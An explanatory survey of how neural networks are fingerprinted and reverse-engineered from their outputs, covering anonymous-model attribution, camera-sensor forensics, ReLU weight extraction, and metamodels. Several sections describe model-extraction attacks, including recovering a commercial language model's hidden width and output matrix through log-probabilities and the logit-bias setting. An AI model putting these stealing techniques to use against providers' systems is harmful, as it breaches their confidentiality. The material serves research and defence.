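# Behavioural fingerprinting of neural networks and the identification of components behind an output

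## What a behavioural fingerprint can say about a network's parts

A behavioural fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a neural network's outputs that distinguishes it from other networks. An image generator may leave a texture too faint to see in every picture, and a language model may use certain words at an unusual rate. People use such patterns to trace fake pictures to their source or to find out which model a paid service really runs. Some researchers also try to identify which parts of the system shaped an output, which requires much more evidence.

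On 11 March 2026 a free language model called Hunter Alpha appeared anonymously on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. When Reuters tested it, the chatbot described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, according to *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, a copy of the Reuters story on LexisNexis. Speculation settled on the startup DeepSeek, whose V4 model people were waiting for. But The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that a week later Xiaomi's MiMo team said Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The team's head, Luo Fuli, used to work at DeepSeek. Neither the self-description nor the training cutoff could have distinguished DeepSeek from another Chinese lab working to a similar schedule.

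In August the same thing happened with a model called Ox Alpha, and this time developers looked at its parts, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into the word fragments, or tokens, that a language model works with. They also compared the error messages from its reasoning mode and some patterns in its output. The most popular guess was that Ox Alpha was closely related to the GLM-5.x series from the Chinese company Zhipu. Zhipu had not confirmed this when 极客公园 (GeekPark) described the case on 24 August in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). A matching tokenizer is good evidence about the tokenizer but weaker evidence about the rest of the model, because another lab can reuse a tokenizer.

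### Parts, descendants and access

A network's architecture is the layers it has and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, and two networks with the same architecture can have entirely different weights. A component is any separable part that can shape an output. Some components are inside the network, such as a type of layer, or the decoder that turns an image generator's internal code into pixels. Others are outside it, such as the software that runs the network on a particular chip. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each expert is a component. A whole model can also be a component, as in a service that passes easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one.

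A behavioural fingerprint also depends on the network's settings. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, with zero meaning no randomness, so the same weights can produce different patterns of output at different temperatures.

Many models in use are derived from an earlier base model. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training added low-rank matrices, which contain far fewer numbers than the weights they adjust. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so the student can behave like the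 teacher without inheriting any of its weights.

How much an investigator can establish depends heavily on her access to the network. Black-box access lets her see only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets her see the weights and the network's internal activity. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a grey-box setting in which the system exposes limited internal information. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a white-box method called REEF, which feeds the same inputs to two models and compares the activity in their hidden layers to judge whether one descends from the other.

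### Identity, presence and contribution

An investigator can make three claims about an output: that a particular model made it (identity), that a component was part of the system (presence), and that the component changed the output (contribution). Each claim needs its own evidence.

Identifying a model requires a reference set, a collection of known models to compare it with. In *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2023) distinguish detection, in which the investigator tests whether the hidden model is one she already suspects, from identification, in which she has no suspect and tries to name the model or at least its family, meaning an original model and its variants. They also distinguish a "walled garden", where the hidden model is certain to be in her reference set, from an open world, where it may not be. In a walled garden she can work by elimination,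 repeatedly choosing an input on which the remaining candidates disagree and discarding those whose answer differs from the hidden model's. Many of the image classifiers they tested took fewer than three queries to identify this way. Hunter Alpha was an open-world case because outsiders had no copy of MiMo-V2-Pro in their reference sets, so the best result they could get was "none of these".

To show from behaviour that a network contains a component, an investigator needs a trace that occurs with that component. The trace should appear in systems that have the component but differ in other ways, and should be absent from systems that lack it but are otherwise alike. If the investigator already knows the model's identity and its developer has published the design, she can check the design instead. The published design is then the evidence, and the fingerprint has only helped her find it.

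To show that a component contributed to an output, someone has to remove it, neutralise it or swap it for another, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. Removing or neutralising a component is called ablation. A component's presence in the model is not enough to show that it contributed. In a mixture of experts, for example, every expert is present, but the router may have sent the tokens of a particular answer to only a few of them.

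A classifier can identify which network produced an output without identifying the network's components. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing with a second network that tries to tell their pictures from real ones. They trained ten copies of one GAN with the same architecture and photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training. A classifier then sorted face images among the ten copies and real photographs with 99.14% accuracy. Two generators could also be told apart when their training sets differed by a single photograph, but not when they shared the same architecture, photographs and seed. Because the ten copies had the same design components, the classifier's accuracy on them doesn't show which components a generator has.

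A claim that something contributed to a behaviour can rest on even less evidence. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) use "fingerprint" in another sense, for a profile of traits. They gave 21 prompts to 18 models and had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.1, grade all the replies, including its own. Among the largest models, scores for resistance to a user's false premises ranged from 0.25 to a perfect 1.00. They call such differences a "direct consequence" of how developers align their models. They may well be right, but the 18 models also differ in data, size and much else, and they did not vary the alignment training alone. The closest they came to an intervention was an unplanned comparison between two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base version could not follow the prompts at all, while the instruction-tuned version could. This is evidence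 that post-training contributes to instruction following, but it does not explain the differences in resistance to false premises.

### Reading, eliciting and inserting fingerprints

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls fingerprinting active when the investigator can query the model and read its answers, and passive when she can only observe outputs to queries she does not control. An existing anonymous essay allows only passive fingerprinting. *Invisible Traces* (2025) combined the two methods and found that they compensate for each other's weaknesses. Passive classification improved with more outputs. Active fingerprinting produced strong signals but depended on specific prompts, and it became less reliable when a developer updated the model or gave it new standing instructions.

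Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services to attract AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. They class the method as passive because the defender cannot question the agent, although the decoys require the agent to write some text before releasing what it is after. They score each of these requirements from 0 to 1 by how much the inputs from different attackers diverge on average, where 0 means the inputs are all the same and 1 means they never overlap. Their system identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using both the names that agents declared and the way they wrote.

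In 92% of runs in a separate test, it correctly identified which of four harnesses (the tools and control loop around the model) was in use. Some of the evidence for the harness is unusually direct. For example, some harnesses mask passwords before the model reads them, and an agent inside one may then try to log in with the masked string. An outsider can then see that the harness has altered the output, which comes close to evidence of contribution.

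The other distinction is where the pattern came from. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) calls a fingerprint "intrinsic" when the model has it without any deliberate modification, and "invasive", or inserted, when someone has changed the model to embed it. For example, a developer can fine-tune a model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, then later test a suspected copy with that prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) objects to relying on intrinsic fingerprints in ownership disputes, on the grounds that anyone who can query a model can extract its fingerprint and falsely claim the model as their own.

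Terminology varies between papers. Liu and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for intrinsic patterns and call inserted ones watermarks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) calls inserted fingerprints "active" and discovered ones "passive". It therefore classes LLMmap, which identifies a model by sending it eight chosen queries, as passive, while Pasquini and colleagues class it as active.

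### From a trace to a probability

Suppose a trace appears in 90% of outputs from systems with component A and in 10% of outputs from other systems, and that 5% of all systems have A. An output arrives with the trace. Bayes' rule gives the probability that its source has A:

P(A | trace) = P(trace | A) × P(A) / (P(trace | A) × P(A) + P(trace | not A) × P(not A))

= 0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

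In a group of 1,000 systems with one output each, 50 have A, and 45 of their outputs show the trace. Of the other 950 outputs, 95 also show it. So only 45 of the 140 outputs with the trace come from systems with A, and a system whose output shows the trace still probably lacks A.

Independent traces in further outputs raise the probability. The odds start at 1 to 19, and each trace multiplies them by 0.90/0.10, or 9. Two traces give odds of 81 to 19, a probability of 0.81, and three give a probability of about 0.97.

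That calculation relies heavily on the outputs being independent. Two outputs from one system come from the same weights and software, so whatever produced a misleading trace in the first may well produce it again in the second. In the extreme case, 90% of systems with A and 10% of systems without A always show the trace, and the rest never do. A thousand outputs from one system then provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.32 however many the investigator collects.

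The 5% matters just as much, but its effect often doesn't show in laboratory tests. If half of the test systems have A, the same trace gives a probability of 0.90.

### When the reference set misleads

Investigators have to estimate the 90% and the 10% from a reference set, and most of the problems come from this step. Suppose that every reference model with component A also learned from dataset D, that no other reference model did, and that the trace really comes from D. The measured rates are still 90% and 10%, and the calculation still returns 0.32. Now suppose that, outside the reference set, D is as common among systems with A as among those without. The trace then carries no information about A, and the right answer is the original 5%. Collecting more outputs makes the error worse, since two traces raise the calculated figure to 0.81 while the right answer remains 5%.

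This problem has come up repeatedly in research on detecting generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large collection whose real photographs are JPEG files, a format that discards some detail, and whose generated images are uncompressed. A detector trained on this collection classified 80.45% of unfamiliar, uncompressed real photographs as real. When they compressed the same photographs lightly, the figure rose to 94.84%, and with heavy compression it reached 100%. Evening out compression and image size in the training data raised detectors' accuracy on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

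*AEROBLADE* (2024) contains an even clearer test of a different detector, which uses a map of the differences between each image and a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. All the images in the test were generated, but saving half of the difference maps as JPEG files made the detector classify that half as real. Compression still confounds some tests. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a test collection in which all the real images have one set of JPEG compression parameters and all the synthetic images have another, so a program could separate them using only the file header.

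The remedy is to include some reference models that have A without D and others that have D without A. For language models, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, did something close to this by removing one difference at a time. They first trained a classifier on text from six public models of about the same size, which differed in data, architecture and training method. It identified the right source 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Some of the text fragments that helped identify a model clearly came from data preparation. For example, "XXXX" pointed to the Japanese model Sarashina2, probably because its training text used that string to mask personal information.

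They then trained their own models. Classification accuracy was 55.6% for three models of different sizes trained on the same text, against 33.3% for guessing, and still 46.1% for three models that differed only in random seed. The drop from 85.0% suggests that a classifier for public models owes much of its success to differences in their training text. Shared data isn't the only cause of the drop, though, since the public models also differed in architecture and there were six of them to choose from.

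Accuracy was still 39.9% when only the starting weights differed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that a random seed biases a network toward certain tokens before any training, and that this bias remains weakly detectable afterwards. The bias is therefore a fingerprint of one set of starting weights and the networks descended from them. It can't be used to identify the architecture, which is the same for every seed.

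### From camera sensors to language models

Fingerprinting was used to identify cameras before it was applied to neural networks. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a camera's sensor respond slightly too much or too little to light. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) averaged the noise in many photographs from one camera to get its reference pattern, then looked for that pattern in new photographs. They estimated the error rates using about 320 images from nine cameras. Khanna, Mikkilineni and Delp (2009) checked the method in *Forensic Camera Classification* and got close to 100% accuracy. It was later used as evidence in court.

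The method became less reliable as phones changed. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, tested it on more than 33,000 photographs from recent phones and cameras. Photographs from many brands matched the wrong device, even at a match threshold that experts trusted to give almost no false alarms. Phones of the same model process pictures in the same way, and that processing leaves a trace which the test can mistake for the sensor's. The reference set is again confounded, this time between two components of one camera, the sensor and the image processing.

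In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018), Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues applied the averaging method used to identify cameras to generated images, and Yu and colleagues replaced the averaging with a trained classifier. Work on text followed a few years later. Suzuki and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Antoun and colleagues with first showing that a classifier can tell language models apart by their outputs. General-purpose models can now do this themselves. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best of them can identify almost perfectly, from a single text, which of the three biggest labs' models wrote it. They are worse at naming the exact model if it is new. They also mistakenly attribute some new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI, perhaps because those models learned from Anthropic's or OpenAI's outputs, as others have reported.

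### Accuracy, AUROC and false alarms

Accuracy means little without the score that guessing would get. We can compare tests with different numbers of models by how far accuracy is between the guessing score and 100%. Suzuki and colleagues got 85.0% for six public models, which is about 82% of the way, and 46.1% for three models that differ only in seed, which is about 19% of the way.

A test for a yes-or-no question usually gives a score, and someone has to choose a threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of true cases above the threshold. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of false cases above it. AUROC (often shortened to AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The GAN fingerprints of Marra and colleagues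 had AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.998 on their first two generators.

A test can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss most true matches when few false alarms are allowed. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, ran the standard camera test on iPhones of one model and software version and got an AUROC of 0.753. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the test detected only 11.2% of true matches. They then subtracted from each score the photograph's average match with the other phones of the same kind, which removes much of what the phones have in common. AUROC rose to 0.986 and detection to 93.8%. The gain is provisional, because they had at most six phones of any one kind and their correction assumes that the right phone is among the candidates.

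For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how rare the component is, and Loison and colleagues say that 5% is too high for forensic work. If 5% of systems have a component, and a test has a 93.8% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, a system that tests positive once has about a 0.50 probability of having the component. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% at the same detection rate would raise that probability to about 0.98.

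## Mathematical results on recovering structure from outputs

The methods described so far compare an unknown network with known ones, with some rate of error. Some kinds of network allow a stronger result without a reference set, because their outputs determine the layers and weights almost completely, and someone who can choose the inputs can work them out. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Charles Fefferman proved a theorem of this kind in 1994 for networks whose neurons use a smooth S-shaped function. Most of the practical attacks came from proofs about ReLU networks, which are easier to probe because their outputs have sharp corners.

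### Boundaries in a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs at which a neuron switches on or off form its boundary. The boundaries of all the neurons divide the input space into regions, and within each region the network's output changes at a constant slope. The slope jumps at each boundary, so an investigator can find boundaries by testing inputs along a line and narrowing down where the jumps occur.

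A first-layer neuron has a straight boundary, because its sum depends directly on the inputs. A later neuron usually doesn't. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two first-layer neurons, a = max(x, 0) and b = max(y, 0). Suppose that one of the second-layer neurons switches on when 2a + b exceeds 1. Its boundary has three pieces:

- Where x is negative, a is 0, so the boundary is the horizontal line y = 1.
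- Where x and y are both positive, it is the sloping line y = 1 − 2x.
- Where y is negative, b is 0, so it is the vertical line x = 1/2.

The boundary bends where it crosses x = 0 and y = 0, the boundaries of a and b, but those two lines stay straight. An investigator can conclude from this pattern alone that the neuron with the bent boundary comes after the other two. The slope of −2 also gives the ratio of that neuron's weights on a and b.

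Rolnick and Körding (2020) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that the structure of a fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, can be recovered from its outputs. Each neuron has a boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches between inactive and active. This boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. The size of a bend gives the weight between the two neurons. The theorem has exceptions, but random weights would produce one with probability zero.

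Recovering all the hidden layers' weights requires further assumptions. Each boundary has to be in one piece, and the boundaries of any two connected neurons have to cross somewhere. Every boundary also has to produce a change in the output's slope. This last condition can fail if a whole layer is off for some range of inputs, since the output is then constant there whatever the earlier neurons do. The method also needs precise outputs, so a developer can defeat it by adding noise.

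Even with perfect access, queries cannot determine a network's weights uniquely, because two kinds of change to the weights leave the output the same. One is reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections. The other is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, the neuron above could compute 4a + 2b − 2 and have its outgoing weights halved. "Recovering the weights" therefore means recovering them up to reordering and rescaling.

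Some networks have more ambiguities. If a neuron is always off when a certain neuron in the previous layer is on, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on any output, so the weight can't be determined exactly from the outputs.

### How far weight extraction has scaled

In small experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the problem like breaking a cipher and recovered much more. They extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, with around 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million. On a small network with two hidden layers, they needed 64 times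 fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's method. But they assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture, so their method recovered only the weights.

Depth was the harder problem. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues report that earlier attacks could not in practice get past the third hidden layer, partly because signals from deeper layers interfered with the measurements. They fixed several such faults and extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. For one trained on MNIST, they recovered 99.68% of the weights that can affect the output, using roughly 300 million queries and under two hours.

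That percentage overstates the attack's success. Over 90% of the weights in such a network are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. The few missing weights affect the output on about a quarter of the sampled inputs. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) trained a copy to imitate the hidden network's outputs, an approach that Rolnick and Körding had dismissed. They chose queries on which a group of candidate copies disagreed most. The largest network they reconstructed had one hidden layer and over 1.5 million parameters, and the deepest had five hidden layers, with every parameter correct to within about 0.0001. They assumed that they knew the exact architecture and that the developer had started from standard random weights and trained in a standard way, so part of the information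 came from knowing how people build networks. The method worked less well on some shapes, especially networks that narrow in the middle and widen again.

All of these attacks use the network's numerical outputs. Many deployed classifiers return only a label such as "cat", which carries less information because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) used labels alone to extract trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same researchers, showed that some neurons almost never switch, and that observing a switch becomes exponentially harder as networks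 get deeper.

For the question of which parts a network has, the most relevant result is about architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recovered the design of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. In a convolutional layer, each neuron looks at a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same small grid of weights, called a kernel. Existing attacks begin by recovering vectors of weights without knowing what kind of layer they come from, and the pattern of zeros in those vectors turns out to contain the design:

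- The nonzero entries form a patch, whose size is the kernel's size.
- The smallest shift between patches is the layer's stride, meaning how far the kernel moves at each step.
- Patches cut off at the image's edge show that the layer pads the image with zeros.
- The number of different kernels is the number of output channels.

Many such networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Pooling adds more slope changes at inputs where two of those values tie, and these changes reveal the size of the pooling window. Liu, Ma and colleagues exactly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, including one with three deliberately different convolutional layers. For one network, finding the architecture took about 210,000 of the roughly 1.5 million queries needed to extract everything. Exact recovery is strong evidence that the identified components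 are present, and it required no comparison with other networks. But the networks were tiny by current standards.

None of this carries over directly to language models, for reasons listed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). A language model takes tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input slightly to measure a slope. It usually has smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and it has attention and normalisation layers that the attacks can't handle. It is also far larger, and it returns numbers of limited precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) extends the approach to gated feed-forward blocks, a standard part of recent language models, but only when the attacker can query a block on its own.

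### The width of a language model's last hidden layer

The last step of a language model is much simpler than the rest. The model condenses what it has computed about the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden vector. The length of the hidden vector is called the model's width. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of only 4,096.

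Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, in which the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might give the following:

| Hidden vector | Logits |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |

An outsider sees only the right-hand column. She can notice that the third logit vector is 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. Every further prompt also gives a logit vector that is a combination of the first two, because all the logit vectors lie in a two-dimensional plane in the four-dimensional space. She can conclude that two numbers are enough to produce each output she has seen.

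The logit vectors span a space whose dimension is at most the model's width. The dimension equals the width if the columns of the output matrix W are linearly independent and the prompts are varied enough. An investigator can therefore find the width by collecting outputs until new ones stop adding dimensions, then counting the dimensions. Rounding errors add small extra dimensions, so in practice she looks for a sharp drop in the singular values of the matrix of logit vectors.

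Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on six open models, and the count was within one of the true width for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but gave a count of 757. They found that the model uses only 757 dimensions, so the method measures the width in use, which can be slightly below the designed width.

Commercial services didn't return full logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens through their programming interface (API). They also offered a "logit bias" setting that let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. So an attacker can use a large bias to push four unlikely tokens into the top five, read their log-probabilities, subtract the bias, and compare the results with the log-probability of the token that was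 already on top. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives all the logits apart from a shared constant, which the attacker can remove by subtracting the average.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in early 2024 on five of the company's models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked them not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. For ada and babbage they recovered the whole matrix W, for $4 and $12, up to an ambiguity like the ones in ReLU networks. The ambiguity arises because transforming W and applying the reverse transformation to the hidden vector leaves the logits unchanged.

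Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same method independently and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. From nearly 6,000 outputs they measured a dimension of between 4,600 and 4,650. They put the model's width at 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured dimension. This is a reasonable guess, but the argument from powers of two is fairly weak, since the widths of babbage-002 and several LLaMA models aren't powers of two. They also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters. The measurement supports this less directly, because width alone doesn't determine a model's size, particularly if the model is a mixture of experts.

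A provider can also fake the width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise too weak to matter for the model's predictions.

Most of these measurements would now be hard to repeat, because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned them. Hiding the log-probabilities is only a partial defence if the bias setting remains, since an attacker can still work out the logits by adjusting the biases until the model outputs a different token. The best attack without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they were available. Removing the bias setting is more effective, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way around it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson,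 Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, for a handful of models and only through workarounds.

### Signatures from the final layer

Two models with the same width almost never have the same W, so their logits lie in different subspaces of the same dimension. The subspace can therefore serve as a signature that identifies a model from its full set of probabilities for a single next token. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) compared an output from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia-70m with the subspaces of that checkpoint and others. The output lay only in its own checkpoint's subspace, even when compared with the checkpoints saved just before and after.

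Because the signature comes only from the final matrix, it can help locate a change in the model. If a service's logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably left the final matrix alone and changed a hidden prompt or an earlier part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a LoRA update to the final matrix would leave a recognisable low-rank change, though they had no efficient way to test for one. The signature cannot distinguish two models that share a final matrix, even if they differ everywhere else, because they have the same subspace.

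Anyone who has learned the subspace can also invent outputs that lie in it. The 2025 paper describes a second signature that is harder to fake. Nearly all current language models have a normalisation layer just before the final matrix, W. This layer rescales the hidden vector to a fixed length, so the possible hidden vectors lie on a sphere. W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse.

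Suppose the toy model's normalisation layer scales the hidden vector to length 1. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) gives the logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.2). Someone who knows W can recover the hidden vector from the first two logits and check that 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The logits (0.6, 0.6, 1.2, 0) lie in the plane of vectors that W can produce, but 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, so this model can't have produced them.

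Finlayson and colleagues tested the check on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, so that the older signature would no longer separate them. Each model's outputs still fitted its own ellipse several orders of magnitude better than any other model's outputs did.

The only known way to forge this signature is to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs, which has been done for a model with a width of 64. The estimated cost of the queries alone is over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters, for which the calculation would also take thousands of years with current methods. The signature is easy to remove, because changing the outputs or the final layer's parameters breaks it. It can therefore help a provider prove that an output is genuine, but it is much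 less useful for identifying a model whose provider wants to hide where it came from.

### Designs that behave identically

All these methods work from the relation between inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish two designs that compute the same function. Such designs may differ only in the order and scaling of their neurons, but they can also differ much more. For example, a fully connected layer can do exactly what a convolutional layer does if its weights are zero outside each patch and repeat from patch to patch. When Liu, Ma and colleagues infer a convolution from that pattern, they assume that ordinary training would hardly ever produce it by accident. The inference is very safe, but it depends on how people build networks as well as on the mathematics.

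A neuron that stays off for every input an investigator can test has no effect on the outputs she sees, so she cannot detect it from them. She can recover at most what Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues call the effective architecture, which leaves such neurons out. In their eight-layer MNIST network, some layers of eight neurons had only six that ever switched within the range they searched.

Two methods partly get around this limit. Classifiers trained on many networks can guess which of several equivalent designs is more likely, and rounding differences on real machines may distinguish calculations that are mathematically equal.

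A component's contribution to an output is harder to establish than the model's structure. In the toy language model, the hidden vector (1, 2) gives the third token a logit of 3, of which the first hidden number supplies 1 and the second supplies 2. An equivalent description of the model replaces the first hidden number with the sum of the two and leaves the second unchanged. The hidden vector becomes (3, 2), and the rows of W become (1, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −2). Every logit stays the same, but the third token's logit now comes entirely from the first hidden number. An outsider can't tell which description matches the real network, so she can't say how much the second number contributed.

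Someone who has extracted all of a network's weights can learn more about which components produced a particular output, by switching off neurons in the copy and seeing how that output changes. This experiment is a separate step after extraction, and so far it is possible only for small networks. The published attacks on commercial language models recover only the final layer, and they don't show which earlier parts produced the hidden vector.

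## Classifiers trained on many networks to predict a hidden network's design

Exact recovery has worked only on small networks. Another approach is to learn from examples. An investigator trains many networks with known designs, sends them all the same inputs and records their outputs. She then trains a classifier, called a metamodel, to predict design features from the outputs alone. To examine a hidden network, she sends it the same inputs and passes its outputs to the metamodel. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, but she doesn't need a theory of how each feature affects the outputs.

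### The kennen experiments

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method under the name kennen, German for "to know". The experiments used small classifiers of handwritten digits, which took about five minutes each to train. Every classifier had convolutional layers, then fully connected layers, then a final layer that scored the ten digits, but twelve features varied. Some belong to the architecture, such as the activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output). Others concern training, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons, and batch size, the number of examples the network processes between updates.

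The options allowed 18,144 combinations, from which Oh and colleagues drew 10,000 networks at random. They discarded those with accuracy below 98% and added ensembles, groups of networks with the same design that answer together. This left 11,282 models. The metamodel learned from 5,000 of them and was tested on 1,000 others. It came in three versions:

- kennen-o sends 100 fixed images of digits. The hidden network returns ten probabilities for each, and a small neural network predicts all twelve features from the resulting 1,000 numbers.
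- kennen-i sends one crafted image per feature. Oh and colleagues started with an ordinary image and adjusted its pixels until the training networks' labels depended on the feature. For example, networks with max pooling would call the image a "1" and networks without it would call it a "0". The hidden network's label is then the prediction.
- kennen-io combines the two. It adjusts 100 images and trains the network that interprets the answers to them.

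Crafting images requires access to the insides of the training networks, which the investigator has, but only to the outputs of the hidden one. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Feature | Options | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-i | kennen-io |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation function | ReLU, PReLU, ELU, tanh | 25.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
| Dropout | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
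| Max pooling | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Kernel size | 3, 5 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | eight sizes | 12.5 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
| Ensemble | yes, no | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Training algorithm | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
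| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Amount of training data | all, half, quarter | 33.3 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 84.8 |
| Portion of training data | seven portions | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| Average | | 34.9 | 73.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |

The best average accuracy, 80.1%, is about 69% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. Pooling and kernel size were easy to detect, while ensembles were hard. When the metamodel got the number of layers wrong, it tended to be off by one, which suggests that it had learned something related to depth.

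These results are fairly good evidence that a network's outputs can show whether it has a given component. Because Oh and colleagues drew the designs at random, networks with max pooling had about the same mix of depths and activation functions as networks without it. The metamodel therefore couldn't predict pooling well just by detecting another feature that usually accompanies it. The number of parameters is an exception, because the other design choices determine it.

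When kennen-o saw only the most likely digit for each of 100 images, its average accuracy was 39.5%, barely better than guessing. For almost every ordinary image, good classifiers all give the same top label, so those labels carry little information about design. The crafted images of kennen-i partly solve this problem, reaching 52.7% with only the top label. Oh and colleagues also say that 100 single-label outputs reveal a great deal about a network, but they base this on kennen-o's 54.4% accuracy with the *least* likely digit, which few real services would return. With a ranking of all ten digits, without probabilities, kennen-o reached 69.7%.

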